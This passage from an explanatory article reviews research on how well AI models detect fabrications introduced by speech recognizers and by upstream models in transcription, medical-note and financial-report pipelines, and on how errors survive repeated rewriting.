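An F1 score means little without the score that a detector with no information would get, which depends on how many clips contain a hallucination. That share can be calculated from a detector's accuracy, precision and recall. If π is the share of clips with a hallucination, R the recall and P the precision, then missed hallucinations make up π(1 − R) of all clips and false alarms make up πR(1 − P)/P. Together these equal the share of wrong answers, or 1 minus the accuracy. GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 71.7%, a precision of 30.1% and a recall of 62.6% on these clips, which gives a π of about 15.5%. Most of the other detectors' results give roughly the same figure. It is lower than the 22.6% for the whole HALAS test set, presumably because that set covers seven recognizers and Whisper large v3 hallucinates less than most of them.

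A detector that flagged every clip would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 15.5% and an F1 of about 27%. Gemini's F1 of 32.8% without the correct transcript and the classifier's 37.7% are not much better.

F1 makes the comparison look a little worse than it is, because it rewards detectors that flag a lot. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is a fairer measure, since it is zero for any detector that ignores the text. An F1 of 32.8% could come from catching 25% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, or from catching 50% with a false-alarm rate of 28%. For every combination of recall and false-alarm rate that gives this F1, the difference is between 20 and 25 percentage points, compared with a little over 60 for the classifier that has the correct transcript.

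The text therefore contains some evidence of invented words. The total variation distance is always at least as large as this difference, so it must be at least about 0.2 for these clips. It could be considerably larger, because Gemini 3.0 Flash is not the best possible detector. At a 1% base rate, though, only about one flag in twenty would be correct, even for the version with few false alarms.

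### Signals inside the recognizer

Whisper computes three values that can be used to check its output: the average probability of the words it wrote, how much the text can be compressed (which reveals loops) and the probability that the audio contains no speech. A classifier using these values had an F1 of 23.6%, lower than flagging every clip would achieve. A very cautious detector can have a low F1 even if its few flags are usually correct, so this score alone doesn't prove the values are useless. But Jasiński and colleagues conclude that the values don't separate hallucinations from the general effects of bad audio. For example, a word can get a low probability because someone mumbled it.

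Whisper's internal states contain much more information. As the decoder generates each piece of text, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect fabrications from these lists, taken over the whole transcript. Its F1 was 65.5% in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, and 62.1% on the separate test clips. It did nearly as well as the classifier that had the correct transcript. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and seemed to extend over the whole output, since averaging the numbers across a transcript worked better than using their peak values.

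The recognizer therefore contains fairly good evidence of whether the words came from the audio, but most of that evidence is gone by the time a downstream model receives the transcript.

### Long fabrications and single words

Jasiński and colleagues also compared which hallucinations their three main detectors caught: the classifier and Gemini, both given the correct transcript, and the network that reads internal states. All three caught the same 39% of hallucinations, mostly phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, nearly all single function words such as "was" or "The". Gemini caught only 40% of single-word hallucinations, compared with 67% for the classifier and 59% for the network.

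Single invented words should be even harder to detect without the correct transcript. An extra "the" is almost as likely in faithful text as in a fabrication, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Longer fabrications provide more evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each word of a typical fabrication is 1.5 times as likely to occur in fabricated text as in faithful text, and that the words are independent. One such word would raise the probability of fabrication from 1% to only 1.5%. Ten would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability to 37%. Real words are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

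The passage about blood in the stool and metformin that Jiang and colleagues found is one of the easier cases to detect because it is twelve words long. Most of the fabrications in HALAS are much shorter, and the most frequent phrases are only one or two words long. These are usually harmless, but an invented "no" before "chest pain" would be harmful.

### Whole conversations and stronger readers

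An F1 of 32.8% probably understates what a text-only reader could do. Most of the test clips last between 1 and 12 seconds, and Gemini saw each one in isolation. In a clip of only a few words, a fabrication has nothing to contradict. Gemini 3.0 Flash is also a fast, inexpensive model, and Google and other companies have stronger ones. The clips also come from the most difficult audio, on which Whisper large v3 has a word error rate of 31%, so many transcripts without a hallucination will look odd because of mishearings, and a detector will flag some of them.

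Apparently nobody has published an experiment that gives a top model entire conversations and counts how many of the recognizer's fabrications it flags. The closest studies ask language models to correct transcripts with more context, but they count errors of every kind rather than fabrications alone. *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations* (2026) gave a version of Google's Gemma 4 the complete history of each conversation. The error rate stayed close to that of the uncorrected transcripts, so more context alone did not help this model much.

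*Agentic-GER* (2026) had more success by using the context differently. A language model scans the full transcript for suspicious passages, has the recognizer transcribe their audio again, and then decides whether to change the text. This lowered error rates in all 32 configurations tested. The transcript was evidently good enough for choosing which passages to check, but the system returned to the audio before deciding what was said.

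*Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports far better text-only detection, but of false content written by a language model, not invented by a speech recognizer. The language model rewrote real news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh to include false or misleading claims, and the researchers turned both versions into synthetic speech and transcribed it. They then tested detectors without giving them any source to compare the text with. The best on transcripts was generally mDeBERTa, a small language model that they trained for the task. Its F1, averaged over altered and unaltered articles, was 84% to 89% on written articles and 83% to 87% on transcripts. The labels mark which articles the language model altered and ignore any errors that the recognizer added later.

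The detectors also had an easier clue, because every altered article was machine-written and every unaltered one was written by a person. To measure the effect, Aristombayeva and colleagues had a language model rewrite truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. ReMBERT, another trained detector, flagged 35% of the originals as hallucinated and 100% of the rewrites. For mDeBERTa, the share rose from 22% to 59%.

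Within a chain of models, style doesn't help distinguish true text from false, so only the comparison within machine-written text is relevant. On that text, ReMBERT flagged 100% of truthful articles and 99% of false ones, so it could not tell them apart. mDeBERTa flagged 59% of truthful articles and 89% of false ones, which suggests some ability to recognize altered facts from the text alone, but its false-alarm rate would make it hard to use.

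### When a language model repairs the transcript

Some pipelines flag suspicious words and also have a language model correct the transcript before anyone uses it. The model can remove fabrications, but it can also add its own.

A language model asked to correct a transcript can add more errors than it removes. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V2 transcripts of Mandarin speech with a simple request to correct them. The character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because insertions rose from 0.12% to 38.76%. In one of their English examples, the transcript was a question about where a hotel was, and the language model returned an apology for being unable to answer. In another, it added a line of dialogue to the end of a passage from a novel.

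Fang and colleagues then divided the task into steps. The language model first decides whether a sentence contains an error and leaves it alone if not. Otherwise it locates the suspicious word, considers its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and chooses one. A final check discards the correction if the reasoning is incomplete. With all these steps, the error rate fell to 4.69%, slightly below that of the original transcripts. The first step alone reduced insertions from 38.76% to 2.10%.

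Even the full procedure, which made the transcripts more accurate overall, raised insertions from 0.12% to 0.20%. It fully corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 that had been correct, about one for every four it fixed.

Models newer than DeepSeek-V2 have the same problem. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe three sets of recordings and then correct its own drafts. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the drafts that were already correct, compared with 1% to 3% with the audio. The audio may not explain the whole difference, because the instructions differed between the two conditions and some of the "errors" were only changes in spelling. But the text-only instructions were stricter and told the model to leave anything alone if it was unsure.

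A more cautious model avoids some of this damage but also repairs little. Without the audio, Voxtral, an open-weight model in the same study, improved fewer than 4% of its faulty drafts, while Gemini improved about a quarter.

On medical dictation, there is little evidence that Gemini's text-only repair was finding invented speech. The original drafts contained 182 extra words, and the repair removed about 48 of them. But many of the extra words were halves of compounds, such as "post operative" where the correct transcript has "postoperative". These fell from 77 to 40, which accounts for roughly 37 of the words removed.

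Gemini's corrections show that relying on general knowledge can repair a transcript or damage it. Without hearing the audio, Gemini correctly changed "forxa" to Forxiga, a real drug, but it also changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another recording, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal, and Whisper wrote "oxyconosol". Gemini replaced this with "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. "Oxyconosol" is not a word, so a later reader might have stopped to check it. Kudryavtsev and colleagues note that their measures of repair and damage don't count Gemini's replacement, because one wrong word replaced another.

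## Claims a model can check from general knowledge and claims it cannot

Gemini could change "forxa" to Forxiga because Forxiga is a real drug and "forxa" is not, but it could not have used medical knowledge to determine whether the patient was losing hair or hearing. A *general claim* is about how the world is, such as what a drug treats or how large a dose can safely be. Evidence for it exists in many places, including textbooks and a language model's training data. A *particular claim* is about one event or person, such as that this patient takes the drug, and the only evidence for it may be the recording and the memories of the people who were there.

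A model without the source can still detect that a claim conflicts with general knowledge, contradicts something else in the text, or is unlikely. How much this helps varies widely between fabrications.

### From an impossible dose to a common drug

Suppose a note lists a patient's metformin dose as 500 grams a day. Doctors rarely prescribe more than 3 grams, and no patient takes 500, so a model can reject the claim from general knowledge without knowing anything about this patient. Such limits may explain why models catch implausible percentages more easily than implausible dollar amounts, since almost any sum of money is possible for somebody.

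The downstream model has found an error here, but not necessarily a fabrication. Most likely somebody said "500 milligrams" and an upstream model wrote the wrong unit. Deleting the sentence would also delete the true information that the patient takes metformin.

A made-up drug name, such as "oxyconosol", is a little harder to check. A model can notice that it has never seen the name, but the same is true of drugs approved after its training ended, and it may not know a brand sold only in another country. The unfamiliar name is therefore strong evidence of an error, but it doesn't reveal much about what kind of error it is.

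Suppose a note records that the doctor listened to the patient's lungs and found them clear. This finding is so common that general knowledge gives a model no reason to doubt it. But it conflicts with the top of the note if the consultation is listed there as a telephone call, a fault auditors have found in real notes. The model needs both statements to notice the conflict, so it can't do so if a summarizer has dropped the word "telephone". Even with both, it can't be sure which is wrong, because someone may have chosen the wrong appointment type from a menu.

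The hardest case is a common drug that the patient never mentioned, as in the ankle transcript. "Takes metformin" is medically sensible, contradicts nothing and is true of many people, so a model can judge it only by its probability, which helps little. In an invented example, 10% of patients say they take metformin and the recognizer inserts the claim into 0.1% of transcripts, so a transcript containing it has about a 1% chance of being wrong. For a drug that only 0.01% of patients take, the same rate of insertion would make the chance 91%. However, a recognizer that fills gaps with likely words will insert metformin far more often than the rare drug, so a model that distrusts rare drugs would mostly flag patients who really take them.

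A model that checks claims against general knowledge can also accept a fabrication. Suppose a note writer falsely adds that the doctor explained that metformin can upset the stomach. The model may confirm that metformin can have this effect, but that doesn't establish whether the doctor mentioned it, which is the part the note writer invented.

### General claims that models do not know

A model can check a general claim from memory only if it has learned the relevant fact. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 646 pairs of answers to medical research questions. The answers in each pair are nearly identical, but one contains a false detail. In one pair, the true answer links a measure of shock to higher mortality in people "with" head injuries, and the false one says "without". About 54% of the edits swap a term, such as one signaling protein for another, and 31% change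 a number. Most of the edits are, strictly speaking, distortions rather than fabrications, because they alter a finding in the source, but they still test whether a reader can recognize a false medical claim without looking it up.

Earlier tests of this ability were easier than they appeared, because they allowed the same stylistic shortcut as the rewritten news articles that Aristombayeva and colleagues used. In *MedHallu*, for example, people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones. When Kwok and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in MedHallu's answers, it was 88% accurate, though it could not check facts.

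To remove the shortcut, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each true answer in its own style. They then gave it the rewritten answer and the supporting passage from the medical literature and asked it to introduce one error. An automatic filter was meant to reject false answers that shared too little wording with the true ones. On the finished pairs, classifiers that used only style or vocabulary scored between 31% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeBERTa, a small language model the researchers trained for the task, gave every answer the same label.

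Kwok and colleagues then asked language models to label single answers as true or fabricated, and gave them different passages to help. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for fabricated and true answers. Half the answers are fabricated, so random guessing scores about 50%, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3%.

| Passage supplied | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | 91.3% | 71.1% |
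| The passage a search returned | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| A wrong passage | 47.2% | 35.0% |

Without a passage, even GPT-4o did not do much better than guessing. Its macro F1 was 60.2% on balanced data, which means its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by at least 20 percentage points, about the same gap as Gemini's on short speech transcripts. BioMistral-7B, which was trained on medical text, did much worse, with 34.3%. Lack of knowledge was not its only problem, because it reached only 40.2% with the correct passage.

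These questions are general in form, but many of the answers depend on the results of a single study. One pair differs only in whether a threshold on a heart scan is 60 or 50 units. A model could know a lot of cardiology and still not know which is right. Unlike a patient's medication, though, the threshold has been published, so a search can find it. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones probably know more of the medical literature, which should help them with the threshold but not with the medication.

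### When the evidence is wrong

Models did worse with a wrong passage than with none. The paper's abstract attributes both the 91% score with the right passage and the 35% score with a wrong one to the same strong model, but the detailed results show that the 35% came from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. GPT-4o's score fell to 47.2% with a wrong passage.

Kwok and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the passage and are misled by it. The smaller model's score of 35.0% is very close to the 33.3% that a detector gets by giving every answer the same label, which suggests a more specific explanation. The model may have called nearly every answer fabricated because nothing in an unrelated passage supported it. That would be reasonable if the task were to check whether the passage supports the answer, but it does not help determine whether the answer is true.

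As a simple remedy, the researchers had the detector abstain when the passage seemed irrelevant. A program measures how many distinctive words the passage shares with the question, and the detector answers only if the overlap is high enough. In a test where half the passages were right and half were wrong, the average overlap was 0.37 for the right ones and 0.03 for the wrong ones. The detector's macro F1 was 61.0% without the rule and 74.2% with it, but the higher score covers only the half of the cases that the detector still answered, and people would have to check the other half. The detector had the right passage in 99% of the cases it answered.

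The rule therefore makes the detector more reliable but no better at recognizing fabrications. It also depends on wrong passages being obviously off topic. If a hospital system retrieved another diabetes patient's record, the record would share many distinctive words with a question about metformin, and the rule would probably let it through.

In this test, a real search returned the correct passage first at least 93% of the time, because each question had one passage that closely matched it. Adding 997 other medical passages to the collection lowered this rate only to 87% for Qwen3-4B's questions and 91% for GPT-4o's. Kwok and colleagues therefore had to supply wrong passages deliberately to study their effect.

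### People did no better, and the items were selected to be hard

Human readers also did badly, with a macro F1 of 53.3% by majority vote. The three annotators had biomedical training (the abstract calls them "expert clinicians"), and each read 120 pairs of answers. For each pair, they saw the question, a retrieved snippet of evidence and both answers, with the differing words highlighted. Kwok and colleagues explain that the snippet often lacked the fact needed to decide, and they treat the score as a ceiling for any detector that reads such snippets. That seems too strong, since GPT-4o scored 89.5% with a passage returned by a search. The annotators' result mainly shows that medical training doesn't make up for the missing fact.

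When the researchers checked disputed pairs against the full source, they confirmed a factual error in 85.8% of the sample. Most of the rest were plausible additions that the source neither stated nor contradicted. The annotators tended not to mark these additions as errors, even though they are pure fabrications. Excluding these additions raised the annotators' score to 58.5%.

An obvious objection to the whole test is that GPT-4o helped select the questions on which it later scored 60.2%. The researchers kept a false answer only if GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred it to the true one, which should have removed any error that GPT-4o could easily recognize.

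In reply, Kwok and colleagues gave the pairs to two other models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B, and asked which answer was fabricated. Models often favor whichever answer comes first, so each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. The two models succeeded on 37.6% and 41.2% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing, and they tended to fail on the same pairs. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the fabrications themselves are hard to detect, not just hard for the judge that selected them.

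The reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that the pairs are hard for two models other than GPT-4o, but both came from one family, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no capable judge from another family. Models learn from much the same text, so Qwen is likely to have missed a fact that GPT-4o missed. The selection would still have removed the errors that most models detect easily. A recognizer or note writer doesn't discard its unconvincing fabrications, so 60% probably understates how well GPT-4o would detect ordinary false medical claims.

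This objection applies less to the effect of evidence, because the models judged the same answers with and without the passage. Results were similar on MedHallu, where the correct passage raised GPT-4o's score from 64.3% to 74.7% and Qwen3-4B's from 59.2% to 78.6%.

### Errors that conflict with the rest of a note

A claim about a patient is easier to check when the text contains other facts about the same patient. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error in the diagnosis, treatment, next step or cause of an infection. In one text, a 23-year-old collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and the note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. But aortic stenosis normally causes a murmur, and the note says that the doctor heard none. The other findings fit hypertrophic cardiomyopathy,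 a thickening of the heart muscle, and several models made that correction.

Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, with a right or wrong answer written into the case. The other 488 are real hospital notes, and medical students altered half of them. Each alteration had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, which makes the errors detectable by design, at least for a reader with enough medical knowledge. The metformin sentence in the ankle transcript would not have qualified, because it contradicts nothing else in the transcript.

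Two doctors were 79.6% and 71.6% accurate at judging whether notes contained an error. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview was less accurate, at 67.5%, although it flagged about 95% of the faulty notes. Those two figures imply that it also flagged about 62% of the correct ones.

In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 77.0% accuracy with ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro. That beat the five earlier systems they compared it with, but they left out systems that draw on additional databases, so it may not be the highest score on the test. Two copies of the model judge the note separately, and each gives its reasoning and a confidence score. If they disagree, a third copy reads both arguments and decides. The same model working alone reached 69.6%, so the procedure added 7.4 percentage points.

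There seems to be no comparable figure for the strongest models of 2026. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other recent models on MEDEC, but it used model judges to score the answers and did not report detection accuracy. A current model might well exceed 77%.

About half the test notes contain an error, so an accuracy of 77% means that recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by roughly 54 percentage points. That is more than twice the difference for invented words in short speech clips. In the notes, the model can compare the claim with the rest of the case. The comparison overstates how well detectors would do in a real chain, though, because MEDEC's errors replace a correct statement with a wrong one, and a sentence that an upstream model adds may have no connection to the rest of the note.

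Some of the remaining mistakes may come from flaws in the test itself. *MExAS* (2026), a test of AI search that reused part of MEDEC, first excluded errors in treatment and management as too open-ended. It then removed 48 of the remaining 531 texts because they referred to a missing figure, and no reader can reliably judge a diagnosis that depends on a missing X-ray.

### Finding the doubtful sentence without being able to judge it

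An accuracy score can hide the fact that a model flags almost everything or almost nothing. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) exposed this by testing models on two versions of each case, one correct and one with an error. A model reads each version separately and gets credit only if it flags the faulty one and passes the correct one. Flipping a coin for each version would earn credit on 25% of pairs.

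Of 15 open-weight models, 13 got fewer than 25% of pairs right on average across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Random guessing would get 25%, but a model can score lower by flagging too many notes, because one that flags everything gets no pairs right. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of faulty notes and 93% of correct ones, yet its F1 on MEDEC's exam cases was among the highest of all the models. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got 42.3% of the exam pairs right, and its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 38 points.

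Zhang and Beheshti also asked the models to quote the evidence for each verdict. In exam-case pairs where a model had wrongly flagged both versions, its quotation from the faulty note overlapped with the altered sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. The models often picked out the right sentence but failed to judge whether it was true. As the researchers acknowledge, this may be less impressive than it sounds, because the sentence that states the diagnosis in a short case history is the natural one to question, whether or not it is wrong.

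This ability could still be useful if someone checks the quoted sentence against the recording. But a downstream model that acts on its own verdict would often change a diagnosis that was right.

### Chains in which later models do correct earlier ones

In one experiment, passing text along a chain of models seemed to remove fabrications but did not improve factual accuracy. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three language models answer a prompt in turn, in 500 runs. They split each answer into claims and scored each one against a list of reference facts and by asking a model judge. This gave a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy, which they measured separately, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769.

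These models had two advantages that a note summarizer lacks. Each one saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers, so it could have ignored those answers and started again. The prompts also covered ten general-knowledge topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. A later model learned about photosynthesis independently of the first model's answer, so the data processing inequality does not limit what it can detect.

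The fall in the score also combines the effect of correction with differences between the models. Jamshidi and colleagues report the same averages for each model as for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama may just write answers that score well on this measure. When the researchers varied the order in a further comparison, chains ending with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 still did better in last place than in first, where it averaged about 0.42, so some of the improvement probably comes from having earlier answers to revise.

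The researchers also matched claims between successive answers. They classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as hallucinations that remained and 7.3% as worse than before. The later model deleted 11.4% of claims and wrongly changed or removed a further 3.8% that had been correct. The deletions may partly explain why the hallucination score and accuracy both fell.

A more direct test would be to plant a known error in the first answer and track it through the chain. Jamshidi and colleagues describe such an experiment in their methods but give no separate results for it. The corrections they report are therefore of errors that the models made themselves, on subjects where the next model often had the correct information. A model that revised a patient's history in the same way could only replace unusual details with more typical ones.

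## How each rewriting makes a fabrication harder to find

Singh and Pawar ran this more direct test on a chain of models that writes financial reports. They put wrong numbers into the first model's output and measured how often a detector found them after each later model rewrote the text.

The paper introduces the problem with a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An "Analyst" model uses it to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. A "Writer" model reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. A "Reviewer" model, which has no company filings to compare the report with, finds the reasoning sound and approves it. Taken at face value, these numbers put the previous year's costs at about $65.7 billion, so the Writer explained an increase when costs had really fallen by about 4%.

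A false number is easiest to notice while it conflicts with the numbers around it. Suppose the first model's notes also gave Boeing's revenue as $66.6 billion and its gross profit as $3.5 billion. Subtracting the false cost from the revenue gives a loss of $4.6 billion, so a careful reader would notice the conflict. If the Analyst recalculates the profit and reports the loss instead, every number in the text agrees with the false one. If the Writer then keeps only the 8.3% growth rate, a reader would have to work backward to the false cost before looking anything up.

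*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a similar case in a working system, where one malformed byte led to a fabricated industry analysis although every component behaved as designed. Diagnostic messages had got into the text that a language model read as data, and the model wrote fluently about them. Sending those messages to a separate channel fixed the problem.

### What a judge without the source caught

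The four models in Singh and Pawar's chain were copies of GPT-4o mini with different roles. The first, the "Researcher", extracted figures from company filings to answer questions from FinanceBench, a public test. Singh and Pawar then altered 346 of these figures across 140 questions. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. (The Boeing figure is off by only 12.8%, so it seems to be an illustration, not one of the 346.) An altered figure is strictly a distortion, but a reader without the source would find it as hard to detect as an invented one.

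Two detectors then checked each model's output. One was GPT-4o, given only the text and told to flag suspicious claims as a forensic auditor would. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the true ones.

| Output checked | GPT-4o, text only | Number matcher | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
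| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's recall fell most when the Analyst turned the figures into calculations, and fell again when the Writer turned those into prose. The Reviewer made little difference, probably because it mostly edits. One would expect this pattern if recalculating and retelling hide an error.

Part of the fall occurred because some errors dropped out of the text, and no detector can flag an error that isn't there. In a later experiment with the same four roles and no checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures still appeared in the final report. In the earlier experiment, the two detectors together caught 264 errors in the final reports, so presumably at least that many remained in some form. GPT-4o caught 176, which is at most two-thirds of those that remained. By this rough calculation, its recall for remaining errors fell by between 5 and 21 points, depending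 on how many had dropped out.

More seriously, Singh and Pawar do not report how often GPT-4o flagged correct figures. If it also flagged half of those, its 72% would be only 22 points better than guessing. GPT-4o may also have flagged a smaller share of all figures, correct or not, in the later texts, which contain more prose and fewer bare figures. Its recall would then have fallen even if the errors were no harder to find.

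Rewriting also exposed 19 errors, which the detectors caught in the final reports after both had missed them at some earlier stage. Both had missed seven of these in the Researcher's output. The paper states that every error was detectable at the first stage, but its breakdown contains these seven exceptions. The data processing inequality rules out such gains in detection only for an ideal reader.

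### Stronger judges, and numbers that are easier to doubt

Singh and Pawar also gave the Researcher's output to four other models, again without the source. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%.

All the models caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts. Llama caught 71% of the percentages and 49% of the dollar amounts, while Qwen caught 98% and 86%. This is partly because of the size of the changes. Adding 10 points to a profit margin of 5% triples it, whereas no dollar amount changed by more than 40%.

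Singh and Pawar call the limit on detection "structural", meaning that better models will not remove it. They are right about a plausible dollar amount that nothing nearby contradicts, since reasoning alone cannot establish what Boeing spent. But the spread from 51% to 87% shows that the choice of model still matters a lot, and they did not test the strongest models of 2026. They project that Qwen would catch only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, assuming that its recall would decline as GPT-4o's did.

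The filings are also public, so some of Qwen's lead may come from having learned the figures in training. The results may therefore overstate how well models would detect fabrications about private facts, such as a patient's medication.

### Checks between the stages

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and tried to stop errors along the way. Without checks, 60.7% of the altered figures survived into the final report. With one check after the last model, 58.4% survived. With a check, or "gate", at each of the three handoffs, only 16.2% did. Each gate attached a correction for the next model to use.

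They conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify." The comparison can't establish this, because the end check could only detect errors, not correct them, so survival was bound to stay about the same as without checks. In the first experiment, a similar number matcher flagged 67.1% of the errors in the final reports, so an end check that could also make corrections would probably have removed many of them. It might still have left growth rates and explanations based on the wrong figures. That possibility is a good reason to check early, but the experiment did not measure it.

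Each gate is a program that compares the numbers in the text with the true figures and accepts differences of up to 2%. A downstream model without the source could not make this comparison. Singh and Pawar's "false positive rate" of 0.4% applies to these gates, not to the GPT-4o judge. It is the share of gate interventions that were wrong (one of 266), so it measures precision rather than the false-alarm rate.

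Singh and Pawar use the gates' results to build a model of the whole chain. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally "invisible". The chance that it escapes from one state to the next is the share of errors that the gate between them misses, which they put at 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. They treat the sequence as a Markov process, in which the chance of escaping the next gate depends only on the error's current state. The chance of escaping all three gates is then the product:

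0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

By this calculation, at least one gate should catch about 89% of the errors. The measured figure is 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped every gate, more than twice the prediction. (Singh and Pawar compare the prediction with the 16.2% that survived, but that figure leaves out errors that no gate caught and that later dropped out of the text.)

The prediction fails because the gates tend to miss the same errors. If a program cannot match "71200" in its records to "$71.2B" in the text, it will probably fail at the next handoff for the same reason. The second and third gates together caught only about five errors that the first had missed.

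The escape rates are also misleading individually. Each is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text when the gate checked it. Dividing by the errors still present gives a different picture:

| Gate | Errors still in the text | Errors caught | Share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
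| After the Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The second gate did almost as well as the first. The third did clearly worse, but the errors that reached it had already survived two gates, so they were probably harder to match or correct than most. The 89.3% escape rate therefore doesn't show that turning a figure into narrative makes that share of errors unrecoverable.

Catching an error did not guarantee that the next model would remove it. The first gate caught about 261 altered figures, and at least 158 of them still appeared in the Analyst's output. In about a third of all the cases the gates caught, the wrong figure eventually disappeared but the right one never replaced it.

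### Copying, summarizing and translating

A model that only copies the text can hand it on without hiding or damaging anything. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed work instructions containing twelve facts through six handoffs, telling each model to restate everything. With a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts remained at the end in every message format. With a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, between 61% and 82% remained.

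Zeng then planted a false name in the small model's chains. After the third handoff, a program replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with one that appeared nowhere in the instructions. The false name survived the next three handoffs in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, which is about as often as the true name survived in otherwise identical chains (86% to 100%). As Zeng points out, nothing else in the instructions implied the right name, so no model could have corrected it from the text. This is the main difference between these chains and the general-knowledge chains in which Jamshidi and colleagues found falling hallucination scores.

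Summaries are more selective. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 separate chains of 100 handoffs each. Every chain started with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and at each handoff Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the "important parts". On average, about nine of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 handoffs. The city's name survived in every chain, and the cost of $4.7 million usually did too. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly vanished within a few handoffs.

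None of these details was false, but the pattern is discouraging because judges in the financial experiment had more trouble recognizing wrong dollar amounts than wrong percentages. Here, dollar amounts were also more likely than percentages to survive rewriting, though with only one article this could be a coincidence. Human readers rated texts from the ends of such chains as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

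A detail can also survive rewriting but change its meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 survived, but it had changed from the value of a car to a fine to compensation. Someone who checked only whether the original's numbers appeared in the final version might find nothing wrong.

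The damage depended heavily on the conditions. Llama 3.1 8B lost factual accuracy on news articles about four and a half times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. With the randomness of its word choice set close to zero, accuracy through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilized. Stricter instructions helped as well. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that repeated rephrasing and translation often settle into a nearly fixed text or a short cycle, although some chains keep drifting when word choice is random. Once a text has settled, further rewriting does little damage but leaves existing errors in place.

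Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models also damage texts when they have to do more than copy. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with reversible edits, such as splitting a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back. A perfect model would recover the original document. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content, by a measure designed for each type of document.

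Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but made it wrong. A wrong entry is probably harder to notice than a missing one, so a better model may do less damage but leave errors that are harder to find. About 80% of the damage occurred in rounds where a document's score fell by at least 10 points out of 100, so a chain that has copied a document faithfully several times may still damage it badly at the next step.

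### Losing the doubt and keeping the claim

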